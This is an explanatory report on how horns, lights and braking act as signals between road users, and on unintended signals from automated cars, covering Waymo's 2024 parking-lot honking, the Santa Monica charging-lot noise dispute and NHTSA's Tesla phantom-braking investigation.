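# Self-driving cars that honk, flash or brake when no one expected it: minor behaviour that affects other road users

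## How horns, lights and braking carry messages between road users

A car brakes lightly as it approaches a crossing with no traffic lights, and a pedestrian at the kerb sees it slow down and steps out. The pedestrian has taken the braking alone as a message, and would have done the same if the car had slowed for a pothole. In some cars software works the brake, and in some of those it also controls the horn and headlights. Now and then such a car honks, flashes its lights, brakes or creeps forward in a way its makers did not foresee. Usually nobody is hurt, but people nearby still wake up, brake, stop or go in response.

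Traffic researchers separate explicit from implicit signals. An explicit signal is one that a road user makes only to communicate, such as a honk, a headlight flash or text on a display. An implicit signal is a movement, such as slowing down or edging forward, that others read as a message whether or not anyone meant it as one. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on cars that take account of the people around them. It distinguishes the two kinds of signal by whether they change the sender's own movement, as implicit signals do. Brake lights don't fit neatly into either category, because they exist to inform the driver behind but come on automatically when the car brakes.

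Pedestrians respond to how a car brakes as well as whether it does. According to Crosato and colleagues, pedestrians felt comfortable and set off quickly when an approaching car slowed early and braked lightly, while harsh braking made them keep away. The Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, recommends early, light braking in normal circumstances in its *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*. So ordinary, gentle braking also readily prompts people to step off the kerb.

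A self-initiated signal is a honk, light or movement that software produces without a person's command and that others can read as a message. It can be explicit or implicit. Machines have long made simple signals of this sort. Section 27000 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), requires garbage trucks to carry an alarm that sounds automatically when the truck backs up. People understand that alarm because it has a single trigger and a single meaning. A honk is harder to interpret when software triggers it after assessing a whole street scene.

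### Who is driving

Both self-driving cars and cars with driver-assistance systems produce such signals. In a self-driving car, software does all the driving within set conditions, and no person is responsible for watching the road. This is Level 4 on the automation scale published by the engineering body SAE. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) cites the SAE definition, under which the system carries out every part of the driving task even if a human driver fails to respond properly to a request to take over. A driver-assistance system, at Level 2, steers, accelerates or brakes, but a human driver must supervise.

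In a car with driver assistance, the driver normally controls the horn, so the software's signals are mostly movements and the brake lights that accompany them. The driver can overrule the software, but the car behind may already have reacted by then. In a self-driving car, the software also controls the horn and headlights, and there may be no one aboard to wave an apology.

People outside a car often cannot tell whether it is driving itself. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, summarise experiments in which a hidden driver made an ordinary car look driverless. In the one that Harkin and colleagues ran at a German junction, only 18.7% of road users correctly identified the car as automated. In a Dutch experiment by Berge and colleagues, 30% of cyclists noticed unprompted that the driver was missing, and 98% did once the experimenters drew their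 attention to it. Färber (2016), in *Communication and Communication Problems Between Autonomous Vehicles and Human Drivers*, describes a person in the driver's seat who looks out of the window and happens to meet a pedestrian's eye, which the pedestrian may take for a promise to stop. People therefore interpret these cars, including a honk or slowdown made by software, largely through habits they learned from human drivers.

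### From sensor to horn

Crosato and colleagues outline the software that produces the signal as a chain. Sensors deliver raw data, which a perception module uses to describe the surroundings and locate the car. The prediction step estimates what other road users will do next. The planner then chooses the car's movements in two stages: decision-making picks an action, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and path-planning turns that action into a detailed trajectory. Finally, the actuators apply the brakes, turn the wheels or supply power.

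In the crossing example, the perception system detects a pedestrian near the kerb, the prediction system estimates some chance that she will step out, the planner selects a lower speed, and the brakes engage. The software only sets a speed, but the pedestrian interprets the slowing as a message. An error early in the chain looks the same from outside. If the perception system wrongly registers an obstacle, the planner slows the car, and everyone outside sees it giving way.

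Many planners are poorly suited to account for this. Crosato and colleagues write that traditional approaches often treat the people around the car as moving obstacles, although people constantly adapt to what the car does. Such a planner forecasts where a pedestrian will walk and fits the car's path around the forecast, but it ignores that the car's own braking is part of the reason she walks there.

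A rule for the horn or lights can be separate from the planner and, in its simplest form, has a condition and an action. For example, an engineer might write a rule that sounds the horn if a vehicle ahead is reversing and is predicted to come within a metre of the car in the next two seconds. The condition uses perception and prediction, and the action goes directly to an actuator. A honk is an explicit signal and doesn't change the car's own path. A planner that compares paths by safety, speed and comfort would therefore give the same score with or without the honk, unless someone has added a term for its effect on the people who hear it. The condition in this example also doesn't distinguish between types of vehicle, so the reversing vehicle could be another car running the same software. Waymo's self-driving cars did end up honking at each other in a San Francisco parking lot.

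### What the law says horns and headlights are for

An engineer who writes a rule for when a car should honk will probably start from the law, which allows few uses of the horn. Section 27001 of the California Vehicle Code, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, requires drivers to sound the horn as a warning when "reasonably necessary to insure safe operation" and forbids every other use except as a theft alarm. Software can therefore break the law by staying silent when a warning is necessary or by honking when it is not. Section 27000, as printed by Justia, adds that the horn must be audible from at least 200 feet (about 60 metres) under normal conditions, without being unreasonably loud or harsh. On a residential street, a horn with that range also reaches many people who are not part of the traffic.

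Britain's Highway Code allows the horn only while the vehicle is moving and the driver needs to warn others of its presence. It bans using the horn while stationary on the road, or while driving in a built-up area between 11.30 pm and 7 am, except when another road user poses a danger. How much a self-driving car may honk on a residential street at night would therefore depend heavily on what its software classifies as a danger.

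The Highway Code allows headlights an equally limited message. Drivers should flash them only to let others know that they are there, and anyone who sees a flash should never assume that it is an invitation to proceed. The warning suggests that drivers regularly make that assumption. The Code cites a regulation for its bans on using the horn but none for its two rules on flashing, although it cites one for a separate ban on lights that dazzle or cause discomfort.

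Drivers ignore these limits daily. The meanings British drivers give a flash of the headlights include "after you", thanks and fury, according to Haynes's *10 highway code rules you didn't know about*. *Interpersonal Communication and Issues for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2017 University of Michigan literature review by Stanciu, Eby and colleagues, adds warning of police or obstacles ahead and pressing another driver to speed up. It also cites a list of five functions of honking: social etiquette, emphasis, displeasure, giving an order and giving notice. Only the last is close to the horn's statutory purpose. Some people also honk to express a view, which the federal appeals court for the western United States has refused to protect as free speech, according to Lowering the Bar's *Ninth Circuit Says Expressive Honking Not Protected by First Amendment*.

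The best explanation for these extra uses is that drivers need a way to handle situations the traffic rules don't cover. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* gives the example of a road that narrows from both sides, where no rule determines who goes first and the drivers have to negotiate. Färber describes a similar problem when a parked car blocks one lane of a busy road and the driver stuck behind it needs someone coming the other way to hold back. An oncoming driver who is willing to do so slows down, but slowing is ambiguous because a car may keep a larger gap than usual for many reasons. The oncoming driver therefore also flashes the headlights, which is against the rules but gets the traffic moving.

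### How often people signal at all

Lee and colleagues counted how often drivers used horns and headlights to signal to pedestrians. In November and December 2017, their teams observed six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich, on roads where the speed limit was mostly 50 km/h. They picked out pedestrians who were about to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver, and both described what they saw into a voice recorder. Of the 989 observations, 701 were interactions, in which both parties reached the shared space at about the same time.

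In those 701 interactions the observers recorded no honks and two headlight flashes, one in Leeds and one in Athens. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. Slowing was more common at the Munich zebra crossing, where pedestrians had priority and roughly three quarters of the vehicles slowed for the person being observed. None slowed at a spot in the same city where people crossed without a marked crossing. The team also questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens about half said they had used no information from the driver. The Munich answers looked different, but they came from only 14 people.

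These counts exclude rush hour, when the observers could not follow individual pairs, and eye contact, which they dropped after a pilot because they could not establish it with certainty. Lee and colleagues expect more explicit signals on slower roads and in deadlocks, where two parties at close range have to settle who goes. Parking lots have these conditions. The study also does not cover how drivers signal to other drivers.

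Other evidence also suggests that explicit signals play a small part. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded video of busy crossing situations and called explicit communication "rare to non-existent". Lee and Domeyer report a study of lane changes on German motorways in which Felbel and colleagues had drivers describe aloud what they noticed. Explicit cues such as indicators made up 13% of the cues drivers mentioned, against 42% for movements and 45% for context such as the spacing of vehicles. Stanciu and colleagues concluded in 2017 that road users commonly use explicit signals, but they conceded that little research had measured how often, so counts made since then deserve more weight.

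A self-driving car will communicate with people mostly through its movements, so its braking and creeping need at least as much scrutiny as its horn. Pedestrians seldom hear a horn directed at them, so they are likely to treat one as a sign of something unusual. In a Japanese survey of 140 drivers and pedestrians by Takada, Fukuda and Iwamiya, which Stanciu and colleagues summarise, pedestrians found horns more startling than drivers did. They tended to interpret a honk as a call for attention or a danger warning even when the driver meant it as thanks.

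### The same signal with different meanings

Drivers in Japan commonly tap the horn lightly to say thank you. Färber reports that southern European drivers may honk as they accelerate into a gap, expecting others to yield, whereas a merging driver in central or northern Europe waits for eye contact or a nod. His regional descriptions rest largely on common opinion, and the one of China on a motoring magazine, so they are better as illustrations than as data. Stanciu and colleagues describe a test in which Renge and colleagues showed 22 filmed traffic scenes to drivers in Finland, Germany and Japan and asked what each signal meant. In one scene, a car cuts off a motorcyclist, who raises his middle finger. Finns and Germans generally understood the gesture, but most of the Japanese drivers thought he was saying thank you.

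In an earlier study, Renge found that drivers who had driven less than 2,000 km were 30% less accurate than experienced drivers at interpreting formal signals, and the gap was widest for informal signals such as flashing headlights. People learn what these signals mean by driving in a place. A company that installs the same horn rule in every car it operates skips this local learning unless it adjusts the rule for each city.

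Even within one town, the meaning of a flash depends on what the car is doing. Färber notes that when a driver with right of way slows down and flashes, others take it as an offer to let them go. If she flashes while holding her speed or accelerating, she is insisting on her priority. This can cause problems when separate parts of a self-driving car's software control its lights and its speed. One part might flash the headlights as a warning while the other slows the car for an unrelated reason. Even with both parts working as designed, the driver opposite would see an invitation to pull out.

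That example shows the kind of behaviour this report covers, a minor act such as a flash or a touch of the brakes that was in some way unintended. Sometimes nobody wanted the act, as when a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there. In other cases the engineers wanted the act but did not foresee its effect, as when a horn meant for one reversing driver wakes people along the street.

Minor acts can still contribute to crashes. Crosato and colleagues warn that cautious but unnecessary stops at intersections might lead to rear-end collisions, though they give no figures. Stanciu and colleagues describe a crash in which one of Google's self-driving cars moved out around an obstacle while a bus was approaching from behind. The software had predicted that the bus driver would yield, but he did not. Their review also cites a US government survey in which a false assumption about what others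 would do was the critical reason for 4.5% of all crashes. Misread signals can account for only part of that share, and the reviewers found no good way to estimate how much.

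## Waymo cars honking at each other in a San Francisco parking lot

In late July 2024 Waymo, the self-driving car business of Google's parent company Alphabet, rented a parking lot outside two apartment buildings in San Francisco. The lot gave its cars a place to idle when they weren't making trips or charging, according to a news report reprinted by the blog World Culture Pictorial. Engadget's *Waymo driverless cars have gotten inexplicably chatty* reported that the company was by then completing 50,000 paid trips a week across San Francisco, Phoenix and part of Los Angeles.

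Randol White, who lived next to the parking lot, was glad to see the Waymo cars. The lot had sometimes filled with rowdy crowds on baseball days, and he told the Los Angeles Times that he had expected the driverless cars to be perfect neighbours (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*). The cars started honking on 28 July, according to a report by the local station KRON that NewsNation carried as *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

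### Three weeks of honking

The noise came at all hours. Christopher Cherry, another resident, said it was worst at about 4 a.m. and during the evening rush hour, according to Just Auto. The cars appeared to leave for their charging depot at around 4 a.m., so many of them would have been moving at once. A neighbour named Pofsky gave a rough estimate of one honk every four seconds, in the report that World Culture Pictorial reprinted. IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* reports that another resident said he had woken up more often in two weeks than in the previous 20 years.

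Sophia Tung, a software engineer, woke to car horns at around 5 a.m. She pointed two cameras at the lot and on 5 August began a 24-hour livestream, set to relaxing music, which drew viewers from as far away as Europe. She also used the stream to look for a pattern, and NewsNation reports that she noticed more honking when the cars crowded together or when the queue spilled out onto the road.

White asked Waymo to fix the problem and had heard nothing back when he spoke to the Los Angeles Times. He also had no driver to talk to, which he compared to "yelling into the void". Waymo told the newspaper that its cars "may briefly honk" while navigating its lots and that it had found the cause. White objected to "briefly" because the cars honked several times a day and night.

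Waymo announced a first software patch on about 13 August, but the cars started honking again on the morning of 18 August. The next day Vishay Nihalani, the company's director of product and operations, appeared on Tung's livestream to apologise and announce a second patch. The episode lasted 22 days from the first honks to his appearance.

### A rule written for streets

Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli told The Verge, in an item reproduced in techyes' *Self-driving cars*, that the honking came from a feature recently added to prevent low-speed collisions. It makes Waymo's cars honk "if other cars get too close while reversing toward us". Bonelli said the feature had worked well in the city, but the company "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in our own parking lots".

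For the rule to trigger the horn, the Waymo's sensors must first detect a nearby vehicle, and its software must work out that the vehicle is reversing towards the Waymo. The horn then sounds when the gap shrinks below a limit, which Bonelli's statement did not specify.

Some press accounts described a broader rule. Kothari (2024), in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other*, wrote that the cars honk when they sense objects or cars getting too close, but did not mention reversing. If that were the rule, a Waymo would honk at a car that pulled up beside it in a traffic jam, and residents all over the city would have noticed. Waymo's narrower description fits better with a problem that appeared in a parking lot, where cars often reverse.

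The rule makes sense on a street. A driver backing out of a space has a poor view and may be looking at a phone, and a car behind may have no room to retreat. Nihalani said on the livestream that honking reduces collisions between driverless cars and vehicles with distracted drivers. He gave no figures, at least in NewsNation's account, but the argument is plausible.

A 2017 collision in Las Vegas shows what can happen without such a rule. A truck slowly backed into a self-driving shuttle that the city and the motoring organisation AAA were trying out, within hours of the shuttle's first public trip. The shuttle, which had a car behind it, stood still as its designers intended and did not honk. A AAA representative told Mashable, in an article reprinted by the blog These Goddamn Self-Driving Cars, that the shuttle would honk only if a pedestrian or idling vehicle blocked its path and failed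 to move for several seconds. A honk might not have stopped the truck, but the driver may not have seen the shuttle, and a horn was the obvious way to alert him.

In the San Francisco lot, the reversing vehicle was another Waymo. Its software can't be distracted by a phone as a human driver can, and Waymo says its sensors cover every direction. It had most likely detected the car behind it well before the horn sounded, so it didn't need the warning. The honking did reach people nearby who were in bed.

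The cars correctly detected a vehicle reversing close by and honked as the engineers had specified. The detection was a false positive only in that the hazard did not call for a honk. The engineers had in effect assumed that a human was driving the other vehicle, and the honking rule did not check for one.

### How many pairs a full lot contains

The rule involves two cars at a time, so the number of possible honking encounters depends on the number of pairs, which grows faster than the number of cars. Each of *n* manoeuvring cars can meet *n* − 1 others, and halving the product to avoid counting each pair twice gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two cars form 1 pair, 10 form 45 and 30 form 435.

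When 10 vehicles are manoeuvring, the honking rule can apply in 9 pairs if only one vehicle is a Waymo, and in all 45 pairs if they all are. Between two Waymos, it can also apply in both directions, since either car may be the one that reverses. With 30 vehicles, the figures are 29 pairs and 435. A Waymo on an ordinary street mostly meets human drivers, so street driving would have given the company little warning of this.

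The formula counts possible pairs of cars rather than actual honks, so it includes cars parked at opposite ends of a lot that will never come close enough to set off the rule. If each car stays in its own row with a few fixed neighbours, honks might rise only in proportion to the number of cars. If cars circulate in search of a space instead, nearly any car can meet any other, and honks would rise closer to the square of that number. The news report on World Culture Pictorial states that honks became more frequent as the lot became more crowded, which agrees with Tung's observation, but a neighbour would notice more honking in either case. Comparing the number of honks with the number of cars would show which pattern holds, and recordings from a livestream like Tung's could supply the counts.

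Parking adds to the problem because it involves a lot of reversing, and a car backing towards a Waymo triggers the honking rule. A car on a street might go a whole trip without anyone backing towards it. In the lot, Waymos backed into spaces and manoeuvred around one another through the night.

### What the first patch missed

Bonelli said that with the updated software the cars "should keep the noise down for our neighbors", but he did not describe the change. The best account of what happened next is a Verge report of 18 August, which relies on emails and video from Tung and survives in techyes' *Waymo honking san francisco parking lot depot fix not working*.

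On the first night after the patch, several cars missed the lot and drove into a cul-de-sac next to Tung's building, where they got stuck behind one another and started honking. Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) mentions a resident's video of six Waymos going to an adjoining spot, which is probably the same incident. Tung said Waymo quickly barred its cars from the cul-de-sac and held an ice cream social for the neighbours.

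It is unclear whether the patch caused the detour. Changing only a horn rule should not affect where a car turns, so either the update also changed how the cars approached the lot or the timing was a coincidence. If the update did cause the detour, it replaced the honking with another unplanned behaviour within a day.

After a couple of quiet days, enough cars returned at the same time to form a queue in the road outside the lot. One reversed towards the cars waiting behind it. The next car honked and backed up towards the car behind it, which did the same.

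Unlike in the crowded lot, each car in a queue can disturb only the one behind it, so a single reversal in a line of 10 cars can set off at most 9 honks. A patch that silenced the honking would have let the neighbours sleep, but the cars would still have backed up one after another on a public road, where the last vehicle in the line might have a human driver.

The Verge's reporter inferred that cars on the roadway were not under the restrictions that applied inside the lot. If he was right, the first patch stopped the cars from honking where people had complained, but not on the road just outside, in the cul-de-sac next door or anywhere else Waymos might gather. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* had already reported chain reactions inside the lot, so the way one car's reversing set off others was known before the queue formed, but the first patch did not allow for the same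 thing happening a few metres away.

The second patch seems to have taken into account whether the other car is a Waymo. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports Nihalani as saying that the cars no longer honk when they are near each other. This exception should work in any lot or queue, provided that each car can tell which vehicles are Waymos, which it could do by recognising their shape and sensors or by checking positions that the fleet shares. It has a small drawback, because a Waymo that fails to detect another one behind it would no longer get a warning. It is still the better fix, since it stops Waymos from honking at each other and keeps the honks meant for human drivers.

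Accounts from that week differ on whether Waymo had finished fixing the honking. NewsNation reported that upgraded software would fix the problem, while Mogg, writing for Digital Trends, said Waymo had just released the second patch, which should have fixed it. Waymo had made a similar promise a week earlier. A 2026 IBTimes UK article dates the honking to 2024 and warns readers not to mistake it for a new event.

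The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the episode in its AI incident monitor. The entry, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024), classes the honking as an incident on the grounds that the feature's design led directly to the disturbance. That is a fair reading, although the summary is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

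### How Google taught its cars to honk

Eight years earlier, engineers at Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had thought carefully about horns. Google released the project's monthly report for May 2016 on 1 June (date inferred from Fortune, 2016), and the text is still on Waymo's website as *Sounds of the self-driving car* (Waymo, 2016). The report quotes an essay that calls the car horn an "instrument of torture" and states the aim of honking only when it makes driving safer for everyone.

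The engineers had to teach the software which situations called for a honk. A car facing the wrong way might be about to drive down the wrong side of the road, or it might be halfway through a three-point turn. At first the horn sounded only inside the test car, so a mistaken beep would not confuse anyone outside. Each time, the test driver noted whether the beep had been appropriate, and the engineers used the notes to refine the software. This was close to what engineers now call a silent trial, in which software makes decisions but does not carry them out in public. The cars began to honk out loud only after the algorithms had improved.

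The method was well suited to judging whether a particular honk was appropriate, but it could not show how people outside would react, because they heard nothing. Google seems to have recognised this gap, since it said in the report that it hoped the cars would one day predict how other drivers respond to a beep. A tester in one car on a street would also have had no reason to think about 30 cars in a parking lot, even if he correctly marked every honk at a reversing vehicle as appropriate.

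The report also describes different honks for different situations. If a vehicle was slowly reversing towards the Google car, the software might sound two short, quieter pips to alert the other driver. For anything more urgent, it would use one long, loud honk. Google had therefore already chosen a gentle signal for almost exactly the situation that later caused trouble in the lot.

This seems inconsistent with Waymo's 2024 description of its reversing feature as "recently introduced". The company may have dropped the earlier function when it moved from prototypes to a taxi service, or it may have built a new version with different triggers. At Pofsky's rate, two quiet pips would still have sounded every four seconds, though they would have disturbed fewer people's sleep than a full honk.

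The self-driving car start-up nuTonomy made a different choice. Emilio Frazzoli of nuTonomy told Mashable that his cars had no rules for honking because he thought indicators mattered more. To show that a car was "annoyed" with a nearby driver, his team had it play the angry noises of R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*. He said that people didn't find this rude and that it worked pretty well, but he gave no data.

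### Santa Monica, where the sounds were intended

Waymo has a longer-running dispute over noise in Santa Monica, a city next to Los Angeles. It charges its cars around the clock at two lots on Broadway, where contractors also clean and service them. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026) gives the number of cars as 56 and the opening date as January 2025, but Hall (2026), in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, says Waymo began using the lots in November 2024.

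Neighbours in Santa Monica complained about beeps from reversing Waymo cars, a constant hum, lights, loud workers and traffic in the alleys. One resident said in a sworn declaration that the noise woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week, according to FOX LA's *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a 'public nuisance'*. Others compared the charging site to a circus and to "living next door to a spaceship".

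Most of the noise the cars made was intentional. In its 2016 report, Google described an artificial hum for its prototype that rose in pitch as the car accelerated. Google explained that electric cars are quiet at low speed and that pedestrians and cyclists often listen for vehicles before they cross or change lanes. The sound can be critical for people with impaired vision. The designers had also tried the sound of an orca. A reversing beep warns people who might be behind the car.

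The reversing beep sounds whenever a car backs up, even if no other vehicle is nearby, so the amount of beeping depends on how often cars reverse, not on how many pairs of cars meet. The 56 cars backing in and out of charging spots day and night still produce a lot of it. Engineers can't remove the beep by exempting other Waymos, because the person it is meant for might be a worker on foot. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it had been working with federal regulators to reduce the sound, which suggests that it can't turn the beep down on its own.

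Waymo limited work hours, bought quieter equipment and planted trees as a buffer, according to CBS News' *Court halts overnight Waymo charging at Santa Monica Broadway lots*. On 15 December 2025 it deployed an update to switch off vehicle lights during charging and reduce queuing. Waymo said the update should cut incidents of extended waiting by more than half, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. The company made this forecast shortly before going to court, and the dispute continued.

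Some neighbours responded by placing orange cones in the alleys, blocking the entrances, or stopping their own cars so that a line of Waymos formed behind them, which they called "stacking the Waymos". Waymo blamed one resident for about 15% of the reported congestion and said the conflict had led to 53 police reports. In 2025, a court refused Waymo's request for a temporary restraining order against a resident.

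In November 2025 Santa Monica's city council voted 6–0 to order an end to overnight operations at the lots and declared them a public nuisance. Waymo did not comply and sued the city on 17 December. The city filed its own case a week later. On 27 July 2026 Judge Bradley S. Phillips ordered Waymo to stop using the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. According to City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), he found a reasonable probability that the city would win and held that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo. He reasoned that the company could still offer rides at night if it charged its cars during the day.

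Waymo had argued that the sound could not be a nuisance because it stayed below the decibel level at which specific noise rules apply, but Phillips rejected this. His ruling, though preliminary, implies that a company can meet a noise limit and still be liable for waking people up. Measuring the loudness of each beep would not show how often the beeps come or at what time of night.

On 7 August, Phillips refused to suspend the injunction while Waymo appealed (*Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging*, 2026). A week later the California Court of Appeal suspended it temporarily, before hearing the city's side (City of Santa Monica, *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction pending challenge*, 2026). In September the court extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. The order Hall quotes only stays the injunction and makes no ruling on whether the lots are a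 nuisance, although he describes the injunction as "overturned". For now, Waymo can charge its cars on Broadway overnight while the appeal and the city's nuisance case continue. Before the stay, the trial court had scheduled a conference for 23 October 2026 to review ways to make the lots quieter.

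## Tesla's phantom braking and the four-year US investigation

Phantom braking occurs when a car's software brakes without a hazard that would justify it. The best-documented case involves Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from model years 2021 and 2022. On 16 February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation called PE22002 after hundreds of owners complained that their cars had braked on the highway for no reason. NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla and announced the decision on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

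Unlike Waymo's cars, these Teslas have only driver assistance, so a human driver must supervise. PE22002 covered Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, and Autopilot also steers within the lane. WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation* points out that FSD needs supervision despite its name.

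### A sudden loss of 10 to 20 mph

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page summary that closed the case, describes the typical complaint. A car travelling at highway speed with one of these systems on slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop or leave their lanes. Early news reports that the cars could "stop" for no apparent reason were therefore exaggerated.

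Those ranges still cover very different events. A car that loses 10 mph over three seconds decelerates at about 0.15 g on average (1 g is the acceleration of gravity), which is ordinary, fairly gentle braking. Losing 20 mph in one second takes about 0.9 g, close to the hardest braking most cars can manage on a dry road. Vehicle Service Pros' *NHTSA requests Tesla response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* relays from Reuters a complaint by a Model Y owner, who reported that the car dropped from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second and that the braking snapped the owner's head forward. That is a deceleration of 0.5 g or more. An owner in Austin told NHTSA that the braking on a single car varied from a slight easing of the throttle to a full emergency stop.

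NHTSA sought better data than drivers' impressions. Tesla had reviewed recordings of suspected phantom braking and identified 148 as false positives, meaning that the software had slowed the car for a hazard that was not there or did not call for a response. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) asked for the peak and average deceleration in each of the 148, how long it lasted, and the car's speed before and after. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE22002-02* (2024) extended Tesla's deadline to 11 October 2024, partly because Tesla's staff had to review the data from individual incidents by hand.

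The closing summary contains no breakdown of those measurements, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 148 events were mild slowdowns and how many came close to emergency braking. The difference matters to the driver of a following car, because harder braking leaves less time to react.

### Why the complaint counts differ

NHTSA had received 354 complaints over nine months when it opened the case, according to its *ODI Resume* (2022). The closing summary gives 314 for the same date. Other figures measure different things.

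| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 | Complaints to NHTSA, as counted in 2026 |
| 16 February 2022 | 354 | Complaints to NHTSA, as counted at the time |
| 16 February 2022 | 314 | Complaints to NHTSA, as counted in 2026 |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 | Reports to NHTSA, as counted at the time |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 | Complaints to NHTSA |
| 29 June 2026 | 25,731 | Reports from Tesla's own records |
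| 29 June 2026 | 25,900 | Reports to NHTSA or Tesla, without duplicates |

The two figures for 16 February 2022 differ because NHTSA revised its list. Complaints are numbered, and NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) omits 41 of the 354 on the opening list and adds one from the same period. NHTSA gives no reason for dropping the 41. It may have removed complaints that no longer matched its definition of the problem, which narrowed over the four years. In May 2022 the definition included false collision warnings and cases where emergency braking failed to activate. By July 2024 NHTSA had dropped the missed activations, and at the close it excluded automatic emergency braking altogether. The 758 reports of May 2022 may also include some that NHTSA later removed, so subtracting 758 from 1,182 would not reliably give the number that arrived afterwards.

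Tesla's count of 25,731 reports is more than 20 times NHTSA's, which is unsurprising because owners of faulty cars usually contact the manufacturer first. The two counts add up to 26,913, so NHTSA must have removed 1,013 duplicates to reach its total of 25,900. The closing summary also lists 3,547 under "Other", which NHTSA describes only as a count of unique vehicle identification numbers. If these are the cars in Tesla's reports, each car averages about seven reports. That would fit the common complaint in 2022 that the braking often recurred during a single drive, but the summary doesn't make clear which vehicles were counted.

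The number of cars under investigation also rose, from an estimated 416,000 in 2022 to 695,000 in 2026, although the models and model years stayed the same. This is most likely because Tesla was still building 2022 cars when NHTSA made its first estimate.

These counts measure how often owners reported phantom braking, not how often it happened, and reporting depends partly on the news. Complaints to NHTSA more than tripled in the first seven weeks of 2022, when the Washington Post reported on a surge in phantom braking complaints. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with an earlier Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Some owners probably learned from the news that other people had the same problem and that a government agency wanted to hear about it.

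Reports later fell to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the investigation closed, by NHTSA's count. These are most likely complaints to NHTSA, since they are far fewer than the totals from Tesla. The fall, like the earlier rise, should be read with caution, because press interest had faded and some owners may have stopped using the system or got used to its habits. Even so, a drop from hundreds of complaints in a few months to three in half a year is hard to explain by these factors alone, and the cars probably did brake without cause less often.

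### How it differs from emergency braking

Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash seems imminent, whether or not the driver has switched on any assistance. NHTSA calls the phantom braking in PE22002 "separate and distinct" from it. The Teslas' emergency braking monitors the road all the time, and the driver hears and sees a collision warning when it intervenes. The phantom braking occurred only while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was engaged, so a driver could avoid it by switching that system off and still have emergency braking.

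The driver behind can't tell which part of the software applied the brakes, because the brake lights look the same. In its first letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2022) asked what warning people inside and outside the car would have that the problem was occurring. The closing summary discusses people outside the car only when considering whether any of them hit the Tesla.

Tesla had dealt with false emergency braking only months before PE22002 began. On 23 October 2021 it released new software to a group of owners trying out FSD. When a car woke from certain standby modes, two of its computer chips could lose communication, and the neural networks that processed video on one of them ran less consistently. The networks could then assign other vehicles a negative velocity, as if a car ahead were coming towards the Tesla, which could trigger collision warnings and emergency braking. Customers began reporting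 the problem the morning after the release, engineers reproduced it that evening, and Tesla started sending out a correction the following day. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) covers 11,704 cars.

In the recall report, Tesla acknowledged that unexpected emergency braking could increase the risk of a rear-end collision, though it knew of no crashes. The company could fix this problem within two days because it came from a specific fault that engineers could reproduce at will. NHTSA identified no such fault in its account of PE22002. The software seems to have been running normally when it misjudged shadows or other features of an ordinary road, and such errors are much harder to eliminate.

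### The move from radar to cameras

In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" this change, but it did not call the change the cause. The timing also doesn't match neatly, because NHTSA dates the rise in complaints to November 2021, several months after the switch and shortly after the recall.

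Tesla had hoped that dropping radar would reduce phantom braking. Andrej Karpathy, then its director of artificial intelligence, defended the decision in a talk in June 2021. Radar generally measures distance and speed well but height poorly, so a manhole cover or an overpass can produce a false reading. Yoney (2021) says in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* that this may be why some cars brake suddenly for nothing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Karpathy claimed that the camera-only system significantly outperformed the previous one after training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video.

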